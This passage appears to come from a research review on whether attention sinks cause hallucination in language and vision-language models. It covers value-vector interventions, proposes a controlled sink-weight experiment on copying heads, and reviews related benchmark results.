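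*Focus Matters* (2026) controls for this by keeping the original description fixed, so the answer cannot become shorter, and measuring how an intervention changes the probability of each object word. Replacing the value vectors of certain tokens that receive little attention with their average made hallucinated object words about 14% less likely on average, while largely preserving the probability of words for real objects. Replacing them with values from a different image lowered the probability of hallucinated words by about 17%, so the benefit did not depend on adding correct information. Because the intervention targeted low-attention tokens, it did not test the effect of changing sinks.

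### What would show a causal link

An intervention that reduces hallucination shows that the thing it changed can affect the answer, but not that this thing causes ordinary hallucinations. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025), for instance, treats attention as a step through which the image and text affect the answer, and reports that strengthening attention to the image makes the model rely more on the image. This could reduce hallucination even if the model's attention had been normal when it hallucinated.

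The missing experiment would change only the sink's weight in text-only models and measure whether the source supports the answer. It would naturally start with the copying heads, where sink attention has been the best indicator of unsupported answers. In the Google example, lowering the sink's weight in these heads should make the model more likely to answer "2001", the year in the passage, and raising it should make "1998" more likely. Changing the year in the passage should then change the answer more often when the sink's weight is low. Without a passage, changing the sink's weight should make little difference.

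Because lowering the sink's weight also amplifies everything else the head reads, the experiment needs random heads as a control. These should be in the same layers and have similar weights on the first token and output vectors of similar length. If weakening the sink in random heads worked equally well, the effect would not be specific to retrieving the source. A second control would leave attention unchanged and scale up the copying heads' output vectors by the same factor. If that gave the same result, the sink would matter only because it changes the size of the output. Researchers should also report answer length and refusals, and compare the probabilities of "2001" and "1998" with the rest of the text held fixed.

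No published study appears to have done this. Han and colleagues came closest, but they measured accuracy and chose heads by their effect on it. Zhu and colleagues' scaled-weight results give a rough idea of what to expect when a text is supplied. Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, scaling the first token's weight raised Llama's scores on RACE and QuAC by about one point each, which is within the variation between runs. It lowered Gemma's score on QuAC by almost three points. But Zhu and colleagues scaled every head by the same factor, so these averages could hide an effect in a few copying heads.
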